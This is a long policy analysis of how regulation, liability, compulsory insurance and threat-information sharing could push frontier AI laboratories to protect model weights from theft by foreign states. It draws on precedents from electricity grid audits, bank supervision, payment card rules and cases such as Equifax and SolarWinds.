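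Regulators can also restrict a company's business until it complies. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets because of failures in management and risk control, and kept the limit in place until 2025. In April 2024 India's central bank stopped Kotak Mahindra Bank from signing up customers online or issuing new credit cards, after examinations in two successive years found serious deficiencies in its computer security, including patching, access control and protection against data leaks. The bank's shares fell by more than 10 percent the next day, and the restrictions lasted until February 2025.

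Restrictions like these would probably worry a frontier laboratory more than a fine. Its lead over freely available models may be only four to ten months, so a one-month ban on releasing or training models would use up a good part of it. But the government might hesitate to impose such a ban on a company it was relying on to stay ahead of China. A ban on new releases would also leave the existing weights as exposed as before until the laboratory fixed its defenses.

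### How much audits reveal

FERC staff have audited power companies' security every year since fiscal year 2016, together with auditors from NERC and the regional bodies. They request documents, interview employees, watch them work, inspect equipment and check samples of records. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) concludes that most of the companies' security processes met the standards but that possible violations and risks remained. FERC reached the same conclusion in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 report covers "several" unnamed companies and does not count the problems, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

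The report's examples are more useful. A control center falls into the medium-impact tier if the generators it runs have a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts. Some companies left out small generators, such as those connected to local distribution lines. Auditors found companies running more than 500 of these, with a total capacity above the threshold, so leaving them out could wrongly exempt a control center from the medium tier's stricter controls. FERC had explained in 2017 how to count them. An inspector of AI laboratories would need to check for the same kind of error, such as a company leaving test servers or a contractor's machines off its list of systems that can reach the weights.

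Violation counts are harder to interpret. Behr's article describes a decline in violations in ReliabilityFirst's region, but the totals it gives went up. Self-reports rose from 108 to 153 and auditors' findings from 12 to 32, while companies were adjusting to a complicated new version of the standards. Other measures improved. Severe violations fell from 19 in 2012 to none in 2016, and the average violation lasted 104 days before anyone reported or discovered it, down from 221.

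ReliabilityFirst added complacency to its list of concerns. One company was sure a defensive process worked until it rechecked and found that it didn't. The auditors warned that a high count of violations can mean either good detection or poor prevention. Tom Alrich, a consultant on the standards, went further and told Behr he saw no correlation between violations and the quality of a company's security. In his view, the threat of fines leads companies to overspend on what the standards cover and neglect dangers such as phishing, which the standards did not then mention.

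In the western region, companies' reports of their own security violations have risen by 50 percent in four years. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) lists stronger internal controls among the factors that affect how often companies report, so the increase may not mean that companies are committing more violations.

Self-certification has a worse record than either kind of audit. American defense contractors had to protect sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks, and for years the Defense Department largely took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general checked a group of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. Some lacked multi-factor authentication or strong passwords, and some had not fixed known flaws. The inspectors did not choose the contractors at random, so the result does not show how common these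 failures were among contractors overall. The department has since set up a certification program that requires outside assessments for many contracts.

An outside assessor is an improvement only if it is strict. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six companies that scan online shops for compliance with the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. They built a working shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanner demanded, until the shop got its certificate.

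| Scanning company | Approved by the card industry's council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4, which uses Scanner 1's system | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
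| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a test shop that still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Some issued a certificate even after finding flaws that should have meant automatic failure. Rahaman and colleagues also ran a lighter test on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The study covered only automated scans, and the human assessors who also visit large merchants may do better.

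A shop chooses and pays for its own security scanning service, so a service that requires fewer repairs may be easier to sell. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing this arrangement helps. Factories there normally hire the auditors who measure their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

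### Whether to name violators

The OCC (2020) publishes its final orders with the bank's name, in a database that goes back to 1989. Grid regulators, by contrast, have usually withheld companies' names in security cases, even after the cases end. Michael Mabee (2019), an activist who sued to get the names, counted 253 such cases between 2010 and 2019, involving nearly 1,500 companies.

In 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to publish each violator's name, the standards it had broken and the penalty. Electricity trade associations objected that openness "also can benefit malicious actors", Utility Dive reported. In September 2020 the staffs reversed themselves and decided to keep the filings entirely confidential, so even redacted versions were no longer public.

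Supporters of secrecy argue that an attacker who knows which company broke which rule can choose a target and a method. This argument is convincing while the weakness remains, and perhaps for a while afterward if the company tends to repeat the mistake. Mabee (2025) replies in *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee* that the violations in dispute were fixed long ago and that NERC's public list of the companies it regulates would help an attacker more. Thomas Popik of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, quoted by S&P Global (2020), argued that foreign adversaries already know the grid's weaknesses.

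Popik's claim is hard to check, and it is probably truer of the best intelligence services than of other attackers. The case for accountability holds whether or not the claim is true. Without names, customers and investors can't hold a careless company responsible, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is lenient with large companies. Consumer advocates and state representatives were among those who asked for more openness. Secrecy also failed in the most prominent case, since reporters linked Duke to the record penalty within about a week.

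Leaving an AI laboratory's name out of a report would achieve little, because readers could guess which of a few companies it described. A regulator could instead wait until the laboratory had fixed the problem, then publish its name, the rule it broke and the penalty, while keeping the technical details secret.

### Who could audit the laboratories

A regulator with only a few companies to watch could examine each far more closely than the grid's auditors can. ReliabilityFirst, one of those auditors, oversaw about 230 companies in 2017. Inspectors could work at every frontier laboratory all year and follow up on each repair, as they do at the largest banks. They would need to concentrate on weaknesses that could help a thief reach the weights, because the amount of late paperwork would be a poor measure of the risk of theft.

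Finding inspectors would be harder. The people Sahin and colleagues interviewed already complained that auditors of power companies interpret the same rules inconsistently. Auditing a laboratory requires people who understand both AI data centers and the methods of intelligence services. Commercial security firms can test defenses against criminals and insiders, but most people with practical experience of attacks at the level of a foreign intelligence service work for governments or used to.

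Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Fifty specialists at $1 million each, far more than a government salary, would cost $50 million a year. The laboratory in the Gordon-Loeb example would have to add almost ten times as much to its own security spending to reach the level that is best for society. Laboratories could pay through a fee, like the one New York's new AI office will charge large developers. The fee should go into a common fund and the regulator should assign the auditors, because a security firm with only five possible clients would be reluctant to offend one.

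Skilled auditors also need access to a laboratory's internal systems. When outside reviews rated Anthropic at or just below SL3, the company objected that the reviewers had not seen those systems. A regulator with the right to inspect them could settle such disputes, but its auditors would learn the best ways to steal the weights. The regulator would have to vet its auditors at least as carefully as the laboratory vets its own staff, and keep their detailed findings on the laboratory's premises.

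## Liability for a theft

Liability works after a theft, when people who were harmed make the company pay, while inspections try to find weak security beforehand. A company that expected to pay for all the harm a thief did with its weights would have reason to buy as much security as the public would want, even without a security standard. But the threat only works if a lawsuit could succeed. That normally requires a victim who knows about the harm, proof of what caused it, a legal duty the company owed that victim, and a company with enough money to pay.

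The victim must usually also show negligence, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The laboratory in the Gordon-Loeb example would fail this test, because spending another $483 million on security would save society about $1.5 billion.

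### Fraudulent bank transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, determines who bears the loss when a thief sends money from a business's bank account. The bank normally bears it, but can shift it to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's people or systems. The drafters put the first burden on banks because banks generally choose the procedures and can best judge them.

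*Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, a 2012 decision by the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, shows how the test works. In May 2009, thieves used the correct passwords and security answers to send six payments, totaling $588,851, from the account of Patco, a small building company in Maine. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco still lost about $345,000. The bank's software had given the first payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, compared with Patco's usual 10 to 214, but nobody at the bank was reading the scores. The bank had also lowered the threshold for asking its security questions from $100,000 to $1, which gave malicious software on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers.

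The court held that these failures together made the bank's security commercially unreasonable. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out that the bank's authentication technology fully complied with federal guidance, so meeting a standard did not protect the bank from liability. Two years later another appeals court ruled for BancorpSouth, a bank whose customer had lost $440,000 after turning down a procedure that required two employees to approve each payment. In both cases, the party that had passed up an available precaution bore the loss.

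Lawsuits are practical when money is stolen from a bank account because the customer can see exactly how much is missing, has a contract with the bank, and doesn't need to find the thief.

### Chip cards

The card networks shifted fraud losses through private rules. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. From then on, the shop paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The issuer still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, payments made with chip cards at chip terminals rose from under 5 percent of in-person credit and ordinary debit card spending in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022. Shops had a strong reason to switch. Another Kansas City Fed study found that they lost over 9 cents per $100 to fraud on signature-based payments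 with the old magnetic stripe and about 0.02 cents with a chip.

Findings on whether counterfeiting fell depend on who measured it. Visa (2019) published its own figures. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) surveyed the card networks for the Federal Reserve in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*. The Kansas City Fed calculated fraud rates for debit cards, and Hayashi (2026) extended them to 2023 in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*.

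| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Counterfeit fraud at shops that had finished switching to chips | Down 87% from September 2015 to March 2019 |
| Visa | Counterfeit fraud at all US shops | Down 62% over the same period |
| Kansas City Fed and Hayashi | Counterfeit debit fraud per $100 of in-person spending, on networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 9.0 cents in 2015, 6.6 in 2017, 9.1 in 2021, 8.0 in 2023 |
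| Gerdes and colleagues | All in-person card fraud | $3.68 billion in 2015, $2.91 billion in 2016 |
| Gerdes and colleagues | All remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion in 2015, $4.57 billion in 2016 |

Visa had an interest in showing that the switch had worked, but its figures also include credit cards, unlike the Kansas City Fed's. The debit figures suggest an early gain that later disappeared on the largest networks, possibly because criminals make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead.

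Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, so the total grew. Some criminals probably moved online, but the chip rule can't explain the whole increase. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the online fraud rate for debit cards was already climbing before 2015 and, unlike in many other countries, did not surge right after the switch.

A laboratory and its cloud provider could write a rule like the one for card fraud into their contract, so that whichever company lacked a required control would pay for a theft. The rule would cover only the two companies' own losses. Someone in the card system always has to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment, but most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside both companies.

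### Equifax and SolarWinds

After Chinese military hackers stole its records, Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay between $575 million and $700 million in a settlement with two federal agencies and 50 states and territories (Federal Trade Commission, 2019). Even the lower figure was about 17 percent of Equifax's revenue the year before, a far heavier penalty than Capital One's. Equifax's security team had given staff 48 hours to fix the flaw that let the hackers in, but nobody checked that the staff had done so.

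The victims did not have to identify the thief. The hackers routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, published half a year after the settlement. Not everyone had to show that a criminal had used their data, either. People could claim $25 an hour for time spent on precautions such as freezing their credit, according to the Equifax Data Breach Settlement website. Equifax (2024) said there was still no evidence that anyone had sold or used the data.

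The Equifax case is a limited precedent for making a company pay after a state steals from it, because the stolen files listed the victims by name, federal law already required Equifax to protect that data, and the company had disclosed the breach. The remedy also addressed only one kind of harm. Defense One (2020) reported Attorney General William Barr's warning that China could use the data to build "intelligence targeting packages", which credit monitoring does not prevent.

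The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, had less success against SolarWinds, whose software Russian spies had used to reach its customers. In 2023 it sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. It also argued that SolarWinds' weak security broke a law on "internal accounting controls". A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, according to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* by Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), whose law firm had filed a brief supporting the company. The judge wrote that the SEC's reading of the accounting law would let it regulate even the padlocks on storage sheds, and he ruled that the law covers financial records, not cybersecurity.

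The surviving claim concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website that described strict password rules and access limits. The SEC alleged that the company knew it was not following them, and that the password to one of its servers was "solarwinds123". The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but the SEC dropped the case for good that November. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing did not explain what had changed, and the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency was using its discretion.

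The surviving claim was about a false promise, so a company could have avoided it by promising less. The state AI laws also give companies a reason to promise less. The case worried security chiefs too, because some of the evidence against Brown came from warnings he had given his own managers. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports fears that such suits would discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses.

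### Blackouts

Power companies are the standard example of critical infrastructure, and the law largely shields them from liability for outages. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. Another case had already established that the utility, Con Edison, was grossly negligent in causing the blackout. New York's highest court still ruled in 1985 that Con Edison owed Strauss no duty in the building's common areas, because his landlord was the customer for them. The judges wanted to keep liability manageable when one failure could injure millions. Even paying customers can often recover only for gross negligence, because regulators approve terms of service that set this limit.

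Treating laboratories like utilities could therefore reduce their liability as well as increase regulation. That may be a fair trade if a regulator sets strict standards, but it would be a bad one if Congress granted the protection years before the standards came.

### Why a victim of stolen weights would struggle to sue

Suppose a foreign state steals a model, uses it to break into hospital networks two years later, and patients die. Their families might never learn that a stolen model was involved. Even if American intelligence agencies knew, the government could withhold the evidence by claiming that it was a state secret. Plaintiffs often have only two or three years to sue, although many U.S. states start counting only when the victim discovers the harm.

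The laboratory could also argue that the theft made no difference. Open-weight models trail the frontier by perhaps four to ten months, so by then the attackers could have downloaded an equally good model. The families would have no contract with the laboratory, and a court might follow the Strauss case and find that it owed them no duty. People who lost only money would have even weaker claims, since courts often reject negligence claims from strangers for purely financial losses. Victims can rarely sue the foreign state, because American law makes foreign states immune from most lawsuits.

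Weak liability would still leave a laboratory spending too little on security. Suppose outsiders had a one-in-ten chance, after a theft, of making the laboratory in the Gordon-Loeb example pay for the $18 billion of harm they suffered. The laboratory's best spending on security would rise from $174 million to $258 million, far below the $657 million that would be best for society. A laboratory might also find it cheaper to hide a theft, since the state AI laws usually wouldn't require it to report one.

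### The case for making laboratories pay

American courts often hold a careless person liable for someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In 1943 a federal appeals court held a truck's owner liable after his employee left the truck unlocked with the key inside and a thief ran someone over. Courts have since disagreed about stolen vehicles, but AI laboratories would find it hard to argue that theft by a state was unforeseeable, because Anthropic's own risk report describes such attackers.

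Strict liability would go further, because a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The Alaska Supreme Court applied it in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978) to a company storing 80,000 pounds of explosives outside Anchorage. Thieves set off the explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and damaged buildings more than two miles away. The company had to pay even though the site was on land the government had set aside for explosives and apparently met federal rules on location. Burglars had broken in at least six times before, so the court did not consider the crime extraordinary, and it thought a business creating such a risk for its own benefit should bear the loss.

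For activities other than explosives, many courts decide whether to impose strict liability by weighing six factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and its value to the community. Several of these would favor strict liability for a very dangerous model, since few companies hold one, the harm could be enormous, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the strongest attackers. The arguments against are that AI is valuable to the community and that weights stored on a server do no harm by themselves.

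The last point is the most serious objection. In the Alaska case, the explosives blew up at the storage site, which is the danger that storing them creates. The closer parallel for weights is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which the bombers used fertilizer. Victims sued a company they said had made it, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that the bombers' crime, not the manufacturer's conduct, was the legal cause of the deaths. The company had sold its product lawfully and had not been careless in guarding it, so a laboratory that guarded its weights carelessly would have a weaker defense. Still, a judge could easily follow that ruling, and people harmed by the use of stolen weights probably can't rely on strict liability unless a legislature creates it.

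Strict liability would also make a laboratory pay for thefts that no private company could have prevented. That seems unfair, but unlike negligence, it would give a laboratory that can't secure its weights a reason to keep fewer copies, or to wait before training the most dangerous models.

A legislature could avoid the problem of proof by setting a fixed payment for the theft itself. California does this for personal data. Its privacy law, as originally enacted, let people collect $100 to $750 each, without proving any loss, after certain breaches caused by a lack of reasonable security. A theft of weights has no list of victims, so the money would have to go to the government or a compensation fund. Such a payment would be much like a fine, and someone would still have to discover the theft.

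### Compulsory insurance

Even a rich laboratory could not pay for the worst harm that stolen weights might cause. A company has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay, so a law could require insurance. Insurers would then have money at stake before any theft and could demand inspections.

Nuclear liability law offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Sharing the excess gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate, which would be useful among a few AI laboratories with similar models. In exchange, the law caps what the owners must pay. It also excludes acts of war.

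Private insurers are unlikely to cover attacks by states in full. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members that from March 2023 their stand-alone cyber policies must exclude at least those state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Copying a model's weights might not fall under that exclusion, but using the stolen model to shut down a country's hospitals probably would. Insurers also have no past thefts of frontier weights from which to calculate a premium. A compulsory policy would probably need government money behind it. Its premiums would have to depend on how well each laboratory protected its weights, because otherwise the insurance would relieve careless laboratories of the cost of a theft.

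### Whether meeting a standard should protect a laboratory

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if the company has met a stated standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defense against some lawsuits over stolen personal data if their security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The business has to prove that it conformed. The law doesn't require businesses to adopt a framework, but it rewards those that do. The defense would not cover the theft of model weights, which aren't personal data.

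The effect of a safe harbor on effort depends on how strong liability would be without it. Suppose, in the Gordon-Loeb example, that meeting the standard costs $300 million and completely protects the laboratory from outsiders' claims.

| Rule | Laboratory's best spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $174 million | 11% |
| One-in-ten chance of paying for outsiders' harm | $258 million | 8% |
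| The same, with a safe harbor | $300 million | 7% |
| Certain to pay for outsiders' harm | $657 million | 3.5% |
| The same, with a safe harbor | $300 million | 7% |

If liability is certain, the safe harbor cuts the laboratory's security spending by more than half. If liability is weak, as it would be for stolen weights, the safe harbor raises spending, because the laboratory will pay extra to remove even a small risk of a huge judgment. In this example, it would accept a standard costing up to about $470 million. In both cases, the laboratory spends no more than the standard requires, since further spending would mostly benefit other people.

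A safe harbor from liability for stolen weights could be worthwhile if the standard is demanding and the assessor is strict. A standard based on ISO 27001 or a similar general certificate would protect laboratories for work they have already done. Strict assessment matters because the automated scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tested all certified a shop with serious flaws.

The law could also offer only partial protection. Courts could presume that a laboratory that met the standard had taken reasonable care, unless a victim showed that the laboratory knew about a serious weakness and did nothing about it. The Patco court would have reached the same result under this rule, because the bank had bought an approved system and then ignored its warnings. A laboratory that hid a theft should lose the protection altogether. These exceptions would keep some pressure on laboratories to go beyond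 the standard, but they would also give security chiefs a reason not to write weaknesses down. To reduce that incentive, the law could protect a laboratory for a set period while it fixed any weakness it had recorded and reported to its regulator.

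## Sharing information about attacks

A spy service that fails to break into one AI company can try the same method on another, so a company that notices an attack has information its competitors need. Companies can warn each other or the government, and the government can warn companies, but all three kinds of warning tend to get held up.

A company that warns its rivals about an attack admits a weakness and gains nothing until one of them shares a warning in return. Its lawyers may also worry about antitrust law, which limits what competitors can tell each other. If it warns the government instead, it may give a regulator grounds for a fine or a future plaintiff evidence. The government often learns of attacks from intercepted messages or human sources, so it classifies its warnings, and the people who need them can't read them.

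The government warnings that do reach companies may not be very useful. People whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed for RAND said that companies could not always act on what the government sent them, and that dealing with so many agencies was confusing. One person in the industry thought the government shared too many technical details that companies could find for themselves, and too few assessments to guide executives. A laboratory can't sensibly decide how much to spend on protecting itself from foreign states without knowing how hard they are trying to steal from it.

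### How power companies and banks do it

Many industries exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The electricity industry's center, E-ISAC, dates from 1999 and is part of NERC. Its analysts collect reports from utilities, combine them with information from the government and send out alerts. Because NERC also enforces the grid's security standards, E-ISAC's staff are not supposed to pass what utilities tell them to the enforcement side.

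E-ISAC also manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which can detect intruders that a utility has missed. A device at the edge of the utility's network records incoming and outgoing traffic and sends the data, encrypted, to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research center. Analysts there compare the traffic with known signs of hostile activity, including classified ones. If they find a match, they warn the utility without revealing any classified information, and E-ISAC can alert other utilities without naming the victim.

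The utilities in CRISP serve roughly three-quarters of American electricity customers. Participation is voluntary and costs money, so most members are large and many small utilities are outside the program. The sensors have mainly monitored business networks, not the equipment that runs the grid, and they work best against attackers who reuse known servers or methods.

Similar sensors could help an AI laboratory protect its ordinary office network, where many intrusions begin. They would add little inside an SL5 network, which has no outside connections to watch. Laboratories would have to keep customers' conversations out of the data they sent to the government.

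The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, also dates from 1999 but is a private nonprofit that its members own and fund. It has nearly 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries. It cannot punish members, and they can submit reports anonymously. Members label each item with a color that shows how widely others may share it. FS-ISAC depends mostly on what firms notice and choose to report, whereas CRISP collects data automatically.

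### Whether sharing stops attacks

No public study appears to have measured how many intrusions either center prevented or shortened. Membership figures show that companies find the centers worth joining, but they don't measure whether the centers have made the grid or the banks safer.

The government's record is discouraging. The 2015 law on information sharing led to a federal system that automatically exchanges technical signs of attacks, such as the addresses of hostile servers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of signs shared through the system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, only 17 percent of respondents at organizations that used threat intelligence said sharing centers were their main source.

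The SolarWinds case is the best evidence for sharing information about attacks. FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, and it published its findings so that thousands of other organizations could check their networks. But Russian spies had already been inside some of those networks for months, and the victims found out largely because a skilled company noticed its own breach and chose to disclose it.

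The value of sharing warnings depends heavily on how often laboratories notice attacks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a spy service tries one method on five laboratories in turn, with a 30 percent chance of success at each. Without warnings, it has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If laboratories noticed half of all attempts, and each warning immediately blocked the method everywhere else, the chance would fall to 46 percent. If they noticed only one attempt in ten, it would be 73 percent. The last figure is probably the better guide to the strongest states, whose intrusions often go undetected for years. A service that attacked all five laboratories at once would also leave no time for a warning.

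### A law on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce companies' legal fears about sharing signs of a cyber threat, which remains voluntary. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share these signs with each other or with the federal government. The act also exempts the information from public records requests, preserves legal privilege and limits how regulators can use what is shared.

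Congress enacted these protections for ten years, and they lapsed on September 30, 2025. A funding bill revived them on November 12, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Another extension in February 2026 applied retroactively to the original expiry date. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in early November that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years but the Senate version would not.

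Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal of the act without a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. This dispute has little to do with sharing information about attacks. Paul's complaint is partly about the past conduct of the agency CISA, which has the same initials as the act.

Companies can still share information when the act lapses, but without its protections. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. That would affect AI laboratories more than banks, which have shared information for decades.

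Daniel also wants Congress to add definitions that cover distillation. The act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which may be all a rival does when it distills a model through ordinary customer accounts. Stealing weights by hacking fits the existing wording much better.

### What counts as an incident

The 2022 incident reporting act will soon require companies in critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent a draft to the White House on October 1, 2026. The draft was still under review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

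Much of the argument has been over what companies must report. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, describe four tests in the 2024 proposal, any one of which would be enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

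An incident would count even if the affected system had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. At public meetings in June, companies warned that trivial reports would overwhelm CISA. CISA repeatedly asked them to suggest better wording but did not commit to any change. Companies also objected that reports listing their defenses and unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker who obtained them.

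Overlapping rules are another complaint. The act excuses a company from reporting if it has already sent a similar report to another agency, but CISA's proposal did not name any existing rule that would qualify. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report the same incident to several agencies, with different deadlines and definitions.

AI laboratories would face the same problem. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident under some definitions and not others.

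| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would a theft of weights count before anyone was hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | For stolen weights, death or bodily injury | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No |
| CISA's 2024 proposal | Any of the four tests above | 72 hours | Probably, if the rule covers the laboratory |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes |
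| Ortega's proposal, described below | Anything that weakens the developer's case that its model is safe for national security | 24 hours | Probably, for a released model |

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025), listed in the last row, draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. For example, the developer might argue that the model can't help with a major cyberattack, citing test results as evidence. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

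The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's records to find the cause, and then require every relevant developer to improve its security. A voluntary warning can't guarantee that other developers will make those improvements.

Ortega's definition includes near misses, so a developer would have to report them even if no one had died. But developers write their own cases, and a developer that claimed little about its security might have little to report. The proposal also covers only released models, while a spy service may most want the models that developers use internally. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for those too.

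A narrower rule could require laboratories to report any confirmed or reasonably suspected unauthorized access to a system that holds the weights or can copy them. A laboratory would not have to prove that the weights had left its systems, which it may never be able to do. Some reported incidents would turn out to be staff mistakes, but this would be a much smaller problem with a handful of laboratories than under CISA's proposal, which the agency expected to cover more than 300,000 organizations.

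### What exists for AI companies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. By December 2026 there was no clear public sign that it had opened. Mitch and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, a group for frontier developers inside the information technology industry's existing ISAC. They recommend creating it only if the laboratories clearly want it, because companies have ignored several earlier government platforms.

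Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have their own agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced the agreement in March 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how much members share, and the agreement does not bind developers outside the forum.

Federal efforts mostly address problems related to weight theft rather than the theft itself. The clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 handles software flaws. It could help laboratories fix a weakness before a thief used it, but it does not take reports of stolen weights. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to share information with American developers about foreign distillation campaigns. The security agencies' September warning about six China-based firms shows that the government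 can publish specific accusations when it wants to. However, distillation leaves traces in a developer's customer records, and a theft of weights may not.

It is also unclear which agency a laboratory should call. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the White House left CISA out of its new AI task force, and that experts thought this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency for the laboratories and think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to intelligence work than the Commerce Department's AI center.

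### A two-way exchange

Mitch and colleagues give an example of how sharing could work when spies send deceptive emails to several laboratories:

1. Intelligence agencies write a "tearline", a version of their warning that leaves out secret sources, and send it to the lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the laboratories' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems for the signs it describes and report back, even if they find nothing.
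4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the laboratories' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies.
5. Laboratories that found signs of the attack receive more details.

The negative reports are useful because they show how far the campaign has spread. The intelligence agencies also learn whether their warning was any good, which they would seldom find out if information flowed only one way.

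A tearline may still be too vague to act on. The alternative is to give some laboratory staff security clearances so they can read the original intelligence. They would have to read it in a secure room and could not tell most colleagues what they had learned, so an engineer might have to change a system without knowing why. Google already handles classified information, but newer laboratories may lack secure rooms.

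### Sharing among rivals

Having few laboratories makes some kinds of sharing easier. A dozen security chiefs can know and trust each other. Mitch and colleagues cite research suggesting that small, trusted groups spread relevant warnings faster. There is a precedent in finance, where eight of the largest American banks, all competitors, set up a smaller body alongside FS-ISAC in 2016 to work on threats to the whole financial system.

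Those banks had a stronger reason to help each other than AI laboratories do, because one bank's failure can spread to the rest through unpaid debts and panicked withdrawals. A theft from one laboratory does not directly damage the others' systems and may even bring them customers. But a thief with a stolen model would compete with all the laboratories, and a scandal could lead to new rules for all of them.

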